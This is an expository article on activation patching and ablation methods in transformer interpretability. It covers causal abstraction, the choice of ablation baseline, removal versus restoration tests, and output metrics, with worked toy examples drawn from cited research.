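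The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objects that the requirement also depends on which alternatives we consider. If the only colours are scarlet and cyan, then "scarlet rather than cyan" predicts the pigeon's behaviour perfectly and doesn't separate colours that have the same effect. We have to add another red, such as crimson, to see that "scarlet" is too narrow. An experimenter who patches between only two kinds of prompt has the same problem, and needs a third kind to find out which description of the component is too narrow.

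### Mapping a network onto a simpler model

*Causal abstraction* gives a precise meaning to the claim that a group of activations corresponds to one variable in a simpler model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a task from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or both mismatch, and "no" otherwise. A simple algorithm for this task computes B₁ (whether the first pair matches) and B₂ (whether the second does), and answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

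They also describe a small hand-built network for the task. If x₁ and x₂ are numbers that encode the first pair, two of its neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₁ and h₂ are both 0 when the objects match, and one is positive when they differ. The pair (h₁, h₂) therefore corresponds to B₁, with "match" when h₁ = h₂ and "mismatch" otherwise. To test this, an experimenter patches in h₁ and h₂ from another input. The network should then give the same answer as the algorithm does with B₁ set to its value on that other input. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two give the same answer on every such swap, for every variable.

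The test fails if the experimenter picks the wrong unit. Suppose the first pair is (1, 0), so h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, and the other input has (0, 1), so h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. Both pairs mismatch, so the swap should not change the answer. Copying both neurons doesn't change it, but copying only h₁ leaves both neurons at 0, so the network treats the pair as a match and its answer flips.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that interventions can have matching effects in a network and a simpler model even if no one knows where the network stores each variable. *Constructive* causal abstraction therefore also requires a partition that assigns a separate group of low-level variables to each variable of the simpler model.

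Trained networks seldom divide so neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of neurons worked in a network that had learned the matching task, but that the algorithm did fit after a rotation of the activation space, which replaces neurons with directions. A method called *distributed alignment search* finds the rotation:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm and decides how many directions each of its variables gets.
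2. For a pair of inputs, the program rotates both activations, swaps the coordinates that belong to one variable, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network.
3. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible.
4. The researcher measures how often they match on new pairs, which is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

### When any network fits any algorithm

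A rotation is only one way to redescribe an activation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the redescription can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. Their proof makes a few assumptions, most importantly that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it.

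Roughly, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm itself. Because each input produces different activations, the map can identify the input from them, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map can return an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the IOI task, using an algorithm whose one internal variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a reversible neural network as the map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights. This result goes beyond their theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Pythia 410M begins to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at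 every stage of training. When the map was restricted to a rotation, its accuracy followed the model's performance more closely.

In a small network trained on the matching task, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier layers, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in those earlier layers. This difference disappeared with flexible maps.

Many researchers avoid the problem by allowing only rotations or other linear maps, but they need a reason to think that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no case where a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do store sequences of symbols that way. The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that linear maps may miss part of what a network does, while with unrestricted maps researchers will find any algorithm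 they propose.

Linear maps can also make a feature the model doesn't use look like a cause. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but isn't connected to anything later. Suppose its value is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and a separate direction, which the model does use, has a value of −1 for singular verbs and 1 for plural ones. A search can pick the direction halfway between the two. Patching along it from a sentence about a woman into one about a man adds 2 to both values, which moves the verb direction from −1 to 1. The model then writes "are" after "the man", as if gender controlled the verb. The paper reports that distributed alignment search with linear maps finds such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

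Running the imagined model without intervention would expose the mistake, because the model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". This check doesn't help when a direction mixes an unused copy of a signal with the copy the model uses, because the model's normal outputs then match the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They argue that even a contrived map gives real control over the network, so they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they say a claim of this kind can be true without explaining much. Researchers usually want to know what a model will do on inputs they haven't tried, and a good explanation should help to predict that. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables and could then better predict how a model would handle variants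 of a task, such as a price question in Turkish lira.

Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this reply. When they trained a flexible map on IOI sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. An ordinary test on new sentences would not have revealed the problem, because their perfect scores on random networks already came from held-out data. A researcher who claims that a learned subspace carries a variable should therefore test the map on names or topics that the search never used. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the model is also worthwhile, since a high score there means the method would have found the variable whether or not the model had learned it.

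## Choosing the replacement value

After choosing a unit to ablate, the experimenter has to choose a value to replace its output, because a transformer has no setting that means "this head is absent", as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. This value is called the *baseline*. A causal claim about the unit compares what the model does with the unit's own output to what it does with the baseline. Changing the baseline can change the unit's importance score by a large factor.

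### Six common baselines

Let A(x) be the component's activation on an input x, M(x) the network's output, and M(x, a) the output when the experimenter sets that activation to a. The loss L compares the ablated output with the intact one, E is an average, and X′ is another input drawn independently from the same set of prompts.

| Ablation | Value that replaces A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] |
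| Resample | A(X′) |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + ε, where ε is random with mean 0 and variance σ² |
| Counterfactual input | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a matched prompt without the relevant information |
| Optimal | a*, the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] |

For the sentence about Mary and John, π(x) is the same template with three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over many such prompts, which combines the mean and counterfactual methods. Kevin Meng and colleagues, who popularized the noise method in 2022, added noise to the token embeddings at the start of the network, which then affected the later layers.

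Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement is independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Adding Gaussian noise is *partial*, because A(x) + ε still contains A(x). Counterfactual ablation is also partial, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original.

Even a mean can leak information about the input. Researchers usually compute a separate mean for each token position, and IOI sentences vary in length. If only one sentence in the dataset reaches position 20, the mean at position 20 is that sentence's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest sentence.

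### One component, six scores

Suppose a component outputs 4 + s, where s is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The rest of the network subtracts 4, so the final output is s. We can measure the component's importance as the average squared difference between s and the network's output after the component is ablated.

- *Zero.* The output is always 0 − 4 = −4. The error is (−4 − 1)² = 25 when s is +1 and (−4 + 1)² = 9 when s is −1, so the importance is 17.
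- *Mean.* The component's average is 4, so the output is always 0. The error is 1 in both cases, and so is the importance.
- *Resample.* The replacement is 5 or 3 with equal chance. Half the time it matches the original and the error is 0. Otherwise the output has the wrong sign and the error is 2² = 4. The importance is 2.
- *Gaussian noise.* The output is s + ε, so the importance is σ², whatever variance the experimenter picks. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, which here would give 9.
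- *Counterfactual input.* If the matched prompt always has the opposite s, the output is −s and the importance is 4.
- *Optimal.* A constant a gives the output a − 4, and the average error is (a − 4)² + 1. This is smallest at a = 4, so the importance is 1.

These scores run from 1 to 17 for a single component in a network we understand completely. Zeroing gives the highest score because it removes the 4 along with s, although the 4 is the same for every input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same point about attention heads by splitting a head's output into its average over a reference dataset and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

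The score under resampling also depends on when the experimenter takes the average. Scoring each random draw separately and then averaging the scores gives an error of 2. Averaging the outputs over many draws before scoring gives an output of 0 and an error of 1, the same as when the replacement value is the mean.

### Losing information and inserting it

Li and Janson explain such differences by splitting the damage from an ablation into two effects. In *deletion*, the model loses information that the component carried about the input. In *spoofing*, the replacement value inserts misleading information.

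Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs, x and x′, that relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. The intact classifier gives the correct label a probability of 1. Without the component's information, a sensible output would be 50% for each label, and the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the experimenter instead patches in the component's value from x′ while the classifier runs on x, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

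Spoofing can make the network compute as if it had received a different, ordinary input. It can also produce a combination of activations that no training input ever produced, because the inserted value conflicts with the other components' activations. Later layers may then behave erratically. There are separate tests for whether an experimenter has caused this.

In the 4 + s example, the two effects separate exactly. If the replacement B is independent of s, the average error is

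1 + Var(B) + (E[B] − 4)²

The 1 comes from deletion, and the other two terms come from spoofing. Zero ablation adds 16 because 0 is far from the component's usual range. Resampling adds 1 because half the draws point to the wrong sign. The formula doesn't cover the counterfactual patch, because that patch's value depends on s. A 3 in place of a 5 still determines s, but with the sign reversed, so the patch deletes nothing and all 4 points of its score come from spoofing.

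### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest gap

Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed without the component. If two ablations both remove all the component's information about the input, but one does more damage, the extra damage can't be due to the missing information. So they look for the least damaging ablation that removes all this information, and prove that replacing the component's output with a suitable constant achieves this.

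1. Let g(a) be the average loss over inputs when the component is fixed at a. By definition a* minimises g, so g(a) ≥ g(a*) for every a.
2. Take any other total ablation, which replaces the component with a possibly random value B. Because B is independent of the input, the cases where B happens to equal b involve the same mix of inputs as usual. The average loss in those cases is therefore g(b).
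3. The overall average loss is the average of g(B). Every value in that average is at least g(a*), so the average is too.
4. Subtracting the full model's own loss from both sides leaves the order unchanged, so no total ablation has a smaller loss gap than the optimal constant. ∎

Step 2 holds only if B is independent of X. Otherwise, B could be the component's own activation A(X), and the loss would be that of the intact model. The result therefore does not cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement value depends on X.

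In practice, nobody can solve for a* exactly in a large network. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. If the search stops early, the reported gap is too large.

The mean is the optimal constant when the loss is squared error and the output depends linearly on the component, as in the 4 + s example. Otherwise it can be a poor choice. Suppose a component is +1 or −1 with equal chance and the network outputs its square. The output is always 1, so the component's sign doesn't affect it. But the mean is 0, a value the component never takes, and setting the component to 0 changes the output to 0. Mean ablation therefore gives an importance of 1, while resampling and the optimal constant both give 0.

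### The gap on indirect object identification

In 2024, Li and Janson compared these methods on the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They defined loss as the KL divergence between the predictions of the ablated and original models, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
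| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, about eight ninths of the zero-ablation score was spoofing by their definition. Rank correlation measures whether two methods put the components in the same order. By this measure, zero ablation agreed with counterfactual ablation much less than the other methods did, so it changes the order of the components as well as the size of their scores.

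Li and Janson compare their method against counterfactual ablation because they think it was probably the best earlier measure of deletion. A matched prompt shares most of its tokens with the original, which limits conflict with the other components. But the table suggests that the two methods differ mainly on the components that matter most. For the median component, the optimal gap is 89% of the counterfactual gap, yet the mean optimal gap is only about 12% of the mean counterfactual gap (0.0035 against 0.0296). A minority of components with large counterfactual effects must account for most of that difference. Spoofing should be large in cases such as patching names from another sentence into a head that carries names.

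Results from GPT-2 may also overstate the difference between zero and mean ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1% of units most associated with a grammatical rule in each of several models, and ablated them by both methods. The performance drops under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, the average activation is within about a ten-thousandth of zero, so the two methods replace activations with almost the same value. GPT-2's averages are often far from zero, like the 4 in the example.

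*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the model's score by 40.6 percentage points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation. This difference is smaller than the variation between random samples of the dataset. Removing five random heads lowered the score by about 6 points.

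Zero and mean ablation may therefore lead to the same conclusion when the aim is to find a few heads with very large effects in a recent model. This is little evidence about resampling or counterfactual patches, because they insert information even when the average activation is zero.

### The same circuit at 87%, above 100% and below

Testing a circuit often means ablating hundreds of components or thousands of connections at once, so the baseline has much more room to affect the result. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, went back to the IOI circuit, which had kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues had replaced whole components with their means over three-name sentences, and had counted a component as part of the circuit only at certain token positions. Miller and colleagues varied these choices:

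- Resampling from the three-name sentences gave lower faithfulness than the mean. The difference was statistically clear when they replaced whole components, but not when they replaced single connections.
- Replacing connections gave much higher scores than replacing components. With the specified token positions, the median was well over 100%, although this version matches the claimed circuit most closely.
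- Ablating outside components at every token position, and no longer exempting the circuit's own components anywhere but inside the circuit as a whole, gave lower scores.
- Using more sentences to compute the mean steadily raised the score.

The original test treated a head as part of the circuit at some token positions but not at others, so a test that ignores position evaluates a slightly different circuit.

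The order of averaging mattered too. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, but averaging the two ratios (50% and 200%) gives 125%. On the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the ratios. Even with the method fixed, scores for individual prompts varied widely around the average.

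More data would not settle which baseline is correct, even for a small network with a known algorithm. Miller and colleagues used a transformer that researchers had compiled from a program instead of training it. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each character. The positions are the same in every string, so resampling puts the same information back and the output doesn't change. Zeroing the connection erases the position and breaks the computation. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

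Earlier researchers tested three search algorithms that used resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, which they took as the correct answer, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the resampling circuit instead, all three recovered it perfectly. Whether the circuit should include the connection depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. On IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation to those who take that for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name.

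The choice of text used to compute a mean also matters. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and replaced each ablated component's activation with its mean over all the training text. One of their circuits selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a string. It contains one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark of either kind and another that distinguishes the two kinds. A mean computed separately at each position, over only the task's prompts, would largely preserve the first neuron's signal, because every prompt has an opening mark at the same position. The mean over all the training text removes that signal, so the circuit has to include the detector.

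### What later circuit studies found

*Through the Looking Glass* compared removing a set of components with keeping only that set. For removal, zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points. When the experimenters kept the set and replaced everything else, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zero ablation, 5% with mean ablation and 3% with resample ablation. Zero ablation scored best largely because some components outside the set normally lower the predicted token's score. Zeroing them removes that effect, so the token's score can even rise above its level in the intact model.

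*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a case that fits this explanation. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, one selected set of heads kept about 70% of the full model's accuracy when every other head was zeroed. Zeroing only that set lowered accuracy by less than 6%. According to the paper, the kept set may score high because of redundancy, or because heads that interfere with the answer were removed.

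A circuit can also fail completely when the baseline changes. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) built circuits using values from corrupted prompts, then tested some of them using mean values instead. Two circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions scored 0.00, while one in another model scored 0.92. Circuits seemed to be more sensitive to the change when a larger share of connections was ablated.

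In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the choice of replacement value changed the conclusion about whether circuits specialise. Under resampling, circuits found on one band of inputs had a small advantage on that band in every model, which looked like specialisation. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model. Zeroing removed it, and in two models reversed its direction. The paper attributes the apparent specialisation to the resampled activations.

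Small circuits have much lower losses under optimal ablation. On IOI, Li and Janson found circuits with 1,000 connections whose loss was 32% lower than that of the best ones under counterfactual ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had assembled by hand also compared better under optimal ablation. The best circuit of that size had a loss only 29% lower, whereas under the other baselines, automated searches found smaller circuits with losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the handmade circuit is good and that spoofing had raised its loss under the other baselines.

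However, *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that optimal ablation did not reliably make circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. It helped with some circuits on the documentation task, but large gaps remained on IOI. A circuit can have a low average loss and still get the right answer where the full model gets the wrong one.

### The older dispute about missing inputs

Researchers had already argued about baselines for a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. *Integrated gradients*, a popular method for scoring pixels, moves gradually from a baseline image to the real one and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the output on the real image minus the output on the baseline, so they explain the real image's output only relative to the baseline's.

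A common baseline is all zeros, which for an image means black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows that this baseline can give important features a score of zero. A black pixel always scores zero because it equals its baseline, even if it is part of a killer whale that the network has correctly identified. In medical data, zero can be an extreme value. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but a method with a baseline of 0 would give it no importance in explaining why a model predicts that the patient is at risk.

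The article considers blurred images, random noise and the most distant possible image as alternative baselines, and each has its own bias. Averaging over many baselines drawn from a distribution avoids depending on one value, but the researcher still has to choose the distribution. Interpretability researchers face the same choice when they take the replacement value from a mean over prompts instead of a single prompt.

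### Is one baseline privileged?

The case for zero is that it amounts to deleting the component, because components such as attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, note that earlier work had proposed zero ablation as a gold standard. Replacing a head's output with its mean is equivalent to deleting the head and adding a fixed vector, which takes almost as little compute to run. Both are the right tests for an engineer who wants a smaller model, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) says there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value when explaining how the existing model works.

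Others favour patching from a real input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, cite the argument that this sets components only to values they would actually take. That is a good reason to prefer patching to arbitrary constants, but the experimenter must still choose among many real inputs, and Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If the experimenter replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the experiment measures how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is narrower than how it produces the right name.

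Li and Janson make the most precise argument for a single baseline. Their proof identifies the smallest loss gap when the question is how well the model could perform without the component. What the component contributed on a particular input is a different question.

Suppose the component that outputs 4 + s has s = +1 on English text and −1 on everything else, and 99% of the inputs are English. The optimal constant is the mean, 4.98. On an English prompt, replacing the component's output with this constant moves the model's output from 1 to 0.98, a squared error of 0.0004. The average over all inputs is about 0.04. Patching in the value from a French prompt moves the output from 1 to −1, a squared error of 4. The low average error correctly measures how much accuracy the component adds over always assuming English, but the patch shows that the output on an English prompt still depends strongly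 on the component.

The optimal constant can also produce the answer through a mechanism that the model never uses. Suppose later layers hold a spare copy of s, which reaches the output only if the component's value is above 50. On ordinary inputs the component's value is always 3 or 5, and it alone determines the output. But setting it to 60 activates the spare copy and gives a loss of zero, so the optimal importance is zero. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but argue that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task because they would waste capacity. This argument is weaker for IOI, because GPT-2 small has backup heads for that task.

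### "Rather than what?"

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, in *Contrastive Causation* (2005), argued that causal claims have two contrasts built into them, even when speakers leave them out. The full form is "C rather than C* caused E rather than E*". When the component outputs 5 and the network outputs 1, all of these are true:

- The component's being 5 rather than 0 caused the output to be 1 rather than −4.
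- Its being 5 rather than 4 caused the output to be 1 rather than 0.
- Its being 5 rather than 3 caused the output to be 1 rather than −1.

Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation test these claims on this run. The claims are compatible, so there is no further fact about which one gives the component's real importance. Schaffer's view also fits the compiled network, where the positional connection matters if the alternative is no position, but not if it is another string with the same positions.

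Stating the contrast makes a claim easier to challenge, because critics can ask whether that contrast supports the conclusion. They can do this even if a researcher chose a convenient contrast after the experiment to defend the score. If a paper concludes that a head carries the identity of a name, the contrast should be a different name. A score measured against zero would not support that conclusion, however large it was.

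Many questions leave the contrast open, and Schaffer's account doesn't say which one to use when they do. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock offered a way to choose in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015). They rank possible situations by how normal they are, and give more weight to alternatives that are at least as normal as what actually happened. If a gardener fails to water some plants and they die, the plants would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them. We blame only the gardener, because it would have been normal for the gardener to water them but not for the Queen.

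On this view, a baseline is a claim about what the component does by default. The network's training sometimes supports such a claim. *Dropout*, for example, randomly sets activations to zero during training, so later layers learn to work when a component outputs nothing. Li and Janson accept that setting a component to zero then measures deletion accurately, although they expect dropout to spread the computation over more components and make it harder to locate. Zero is also a natural default for a sparse autoencoder feature, which is inactive on most inputs.

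Most heads have no such resting state. "Normal" could then refer to typical IOI sentences or to all English text, which give different averages. The average may also be a value the component never takes, as with the component that is always +1 or −1 and averages 0. A default can therefore justify a baseline when something about the network or its training data supports it, but the right baseline still depends on the question being asked. The contrastive view explains the experimental disagreements better, and it favors optimal ablation only for questions about how much performance the model could keep without the component.

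A researcher can test more than one contrast on the same component. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M sequences with different numbers of the symbols B and C, and measured how far the counts shifted the model's preference between two answer words. They then zeroed selected heads to see how much of the shift disappeared. Separately, they replaced the heads' outputs with their mean outputs from the opposite count to see how much of the shift came back.

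Measuring a shift between two conditions also removes part of the problem with zero ablation. In the 4 + s example, the output differs by 2 between s = +1 and s = −1. Fixing the component at any constant reduces this difference to 0, because the 4 cancels, so zero and mean ablation agree. In a real network, later layers are not linear, so the cancellation is only approximate, which is one reason to check with the second replacement.

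With all the Bs placed first, zeroing a single head removed 91% of the shift, and patching it reproduced 97%. With all the Cs first, zeroing twelve heads removed only 66%, and patching them reproduced only 76%. Li and colleagues warn that a result from zeroing alone may reflect general disruption, and that patching a head can move the answer even if other components would have preserved the shift with that head ablated.

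## Removing, restoring and tracing the route of an effect

An experimenter can test a head's importance by changing its activation in either the clean run or the corrupted run. In a *removal test*, also called noising, she copies the head's corrupted activation into the clean run and sees whether the behaviour breaks. In a *restoration test*, or denoising, she copies the clean activation into the corrupted run and sees whether the behaviour returns. Both tests switch the head between the same two activations, but the rest of the network processes the clean prompt in a removal test and the corrupted prompt in a restoration test, so the two tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the head's importance.

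### Necessary or sufficient, given the rest

Heimersheim and Nanda describe removing an activation as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and restoring it as a test of whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Each result holds only for the current state of the rest of the network. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third, C, which determines the output. All three are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table gives A's scores for three ways C might combine its inputs. B's scores are the same.

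| How C combines A and B | C after removing A | Removal effect | C after restoring A | Restoration effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate: C = A × B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR gate: C = max(A, B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adder: C = (A + B)/2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

If components A and B feed an AND gate, A is necessary while B is intact, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still broken. If they feed an OR gate, A is sufficient by itself, but removing it does nothing because B still works. A removal score of zero may therefore mean that another component can produce the same effect, while a restoration score of zero may mean that A works only in combination with another component. The scores also don't divide the credit between components, since both inputs to the AND gate have a removal effect of 1. Methods such as Shapley values try to do this.

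Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate another complication of restoration with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random English words.

Removal tests identify the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, but restoration tests identify only the neuron. Restoring the head fails because it brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", and the neuron needs both. Restoring the neuron works because its clean activation already reflects all the earlier computation.

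A component that is sufficient in this sense also relies on everything the two prompts have in common. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can't find the components that prepare the model to name a country, because they do the same thing on both prompts. When the prompts are more alike, there is less to restore, so restoring a single component is more likely to be enough. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ this narrowly for exploring a model, and more varied prompts for confirming a circuit.

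Experimenters can also restore several components at once. In their work on factual recall, Meng and colleagues restored the MLPs of several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this method with restoring one layer at a time and adding up the effects. The joint method singled out particular layers much more sharply. We would expect this if some of the layers work like inputs to an AND gate, because restoring any one of them alone would have little effect.

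### Searching with both tests

These gates are easy to build from ordinary network operations. If x = A + B, then max(0, x − 1) is an AND gate and 1 − max(0, 1 − x) is an OR gate. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used toy models of this kind to study automated circuit searches, most of which use only removal. They prove that removal and restoration both recover all the inputs to adders, but only removal recovers all the inputs to AND gates, and only restoration recovers all the inputs to OR gates.

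The result of a removal search on an OR gate depends on the algorithm. ACDC, a widely used one, deletes connections one at a time and restores a connection unless the output barely changes without it. If it deletes A first, the output stays at 1, so A stays deleted. Deleting B then changes the output, so ACDC restores B. If it deletes B first, it keeps A instead. The final circuit includes only one of the two causes, and the search order determines which.

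Faster methods can miss both inputs. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all substitutions from the slope of the output, using two forward passes and one backward pass (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). In the OR gate above, the output is flat at x = 2, so the method estimates that removing either input has zero effect.

A circuit with only one input to each OR gate can still be faithful and reproduce the clean output perfectly, so a search for small circuits will prefer it. But deleting that circuit from the model leaves each OR gate's other input in place, and the behaviour continues. Chen and colleagues call a circuit *complete* if deleting it destroys the behaviour. The smallest complete circuit contains every input to the OR gates but only one input to each AND gate, because removing one input is enough to break an AND gate.

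To find both kinds, they modified three search algorithms so that each ran removal and restoration tests. They then sorted the connections:

- If only removal found a connection, they assigned it to an AND gate.
- If only restoration found it, they assigned it to an OR gate.
- If both found it, they assigned it to an adder.

They tried this on GPT-2 small with three tasks: IOI, predicting a later year, and grammatical agreement. Deleting a circuit found by the combined search did more damage than deleting one of the same size found by removal alone. The combined search was also more consistent. They ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits with 5,000 connections, removal alone gave more disagreements per pair than the combined search did, by about 510 with one algorithm, 127 with ACDC and 15 with a gradient-based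 method.

Faithfulness improved much less. On average, the combined search was about as faithful as removal alone, and both were better than restoration alone. Only the gradient-based method improved clearly when it used both tests. Chen and colleagues concede that the small improvement makes it hard to show that their circuits are better, and describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. However, their own argument predicts similar faithfulness, since a circuit doesn't need both inputs to an OR gate to reproduce the output.

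The gate labels are less certain than the improvement in completeness. If the removal circuit is much larger than the restoration circuit, some connections to adders will appear only in the larger one and be mislabeled AND. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by giving both circuits the same number of connections. They also checked the labels by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing the second connection added little damage for AND gates and a lot for adders, as expected. But the proportions of the three gates varied with the search algorithm, so they are not good estimates of how common each gate is in GPT-2.

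In IOI, the inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. For example, a name mover head needed input from two earlier groups of heads. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function. Mueller recommends a similar combination of tests even when there is no matched pair of prompts. The experimenter ablates a component where it is active, activates it where it is inactive, and counts it as a cause if either change affects the behaviour.

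Both tests describe the model only as it is when the experimenter runs them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, used the gate method to follow circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during further training. Many important components changed, even on a pronoun task that the model already got right more than 85% of the time.

### What to measure at the output

In the table of gates, every effect is a change in a number between 0 and 1. A real model outputs thousands of logits, which the experimenter has to turn into one number. Zhang and Nanda compared several ways to do this, including the probability of the right answer and the logit difference between the right and wrong answers.

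A component that adds a fixed amount to a logit can have a very different effect on the probability, depending on where the probability starts. Suppose a component adds 2 to the right answer's logit and changes nothing else:

| Probability before | Probability after | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |

Measured by probability, the component seems to matter a great deal in the middle row and hardly at all in the others. The top row also suggests why a restoration test that uses probability can miss harmful components. If the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of 0.1%, restoring a head that pushes against that answer can lower the probability by at most 0.1 percentage points. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in the IOI circuit both push against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping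 a name and restored one head at a time, they identified both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability. With random noise as the corruption, they identified both using probability.

Accuracy is cruder still, because it changes only when the top answer changes. If the right answer leads by 3 and removing a head reduces the lead to 0.5, the head's score on accuracy is zero. If removing a second head then reduces the lead by another 0.6, the second head appears entirely responsible for the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda give an example from GPT-2 medium, using a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. The rank of the right answer jumped when they patched around layer 15. The probability jumped around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. A researcher who looked at only one of these measures might identify the wrong layer as decisive.

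The logit difference avoids these jumps, and all three of these researchers prefer it. Its main weakness is that it can also rise when a patch simply damages the model. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 in the clean run and trails by 4 in the corrupted one. A patch that scrambles the model's computation might leave the two equal. The usual recovery score is then

(0 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 50%

although the model has not recovered any knowledge of Paris. It has just stopped preferring Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer separately. In this case the probability of "Paris" would probably fall, since a scrambled model spreads its probability over thousands of words.

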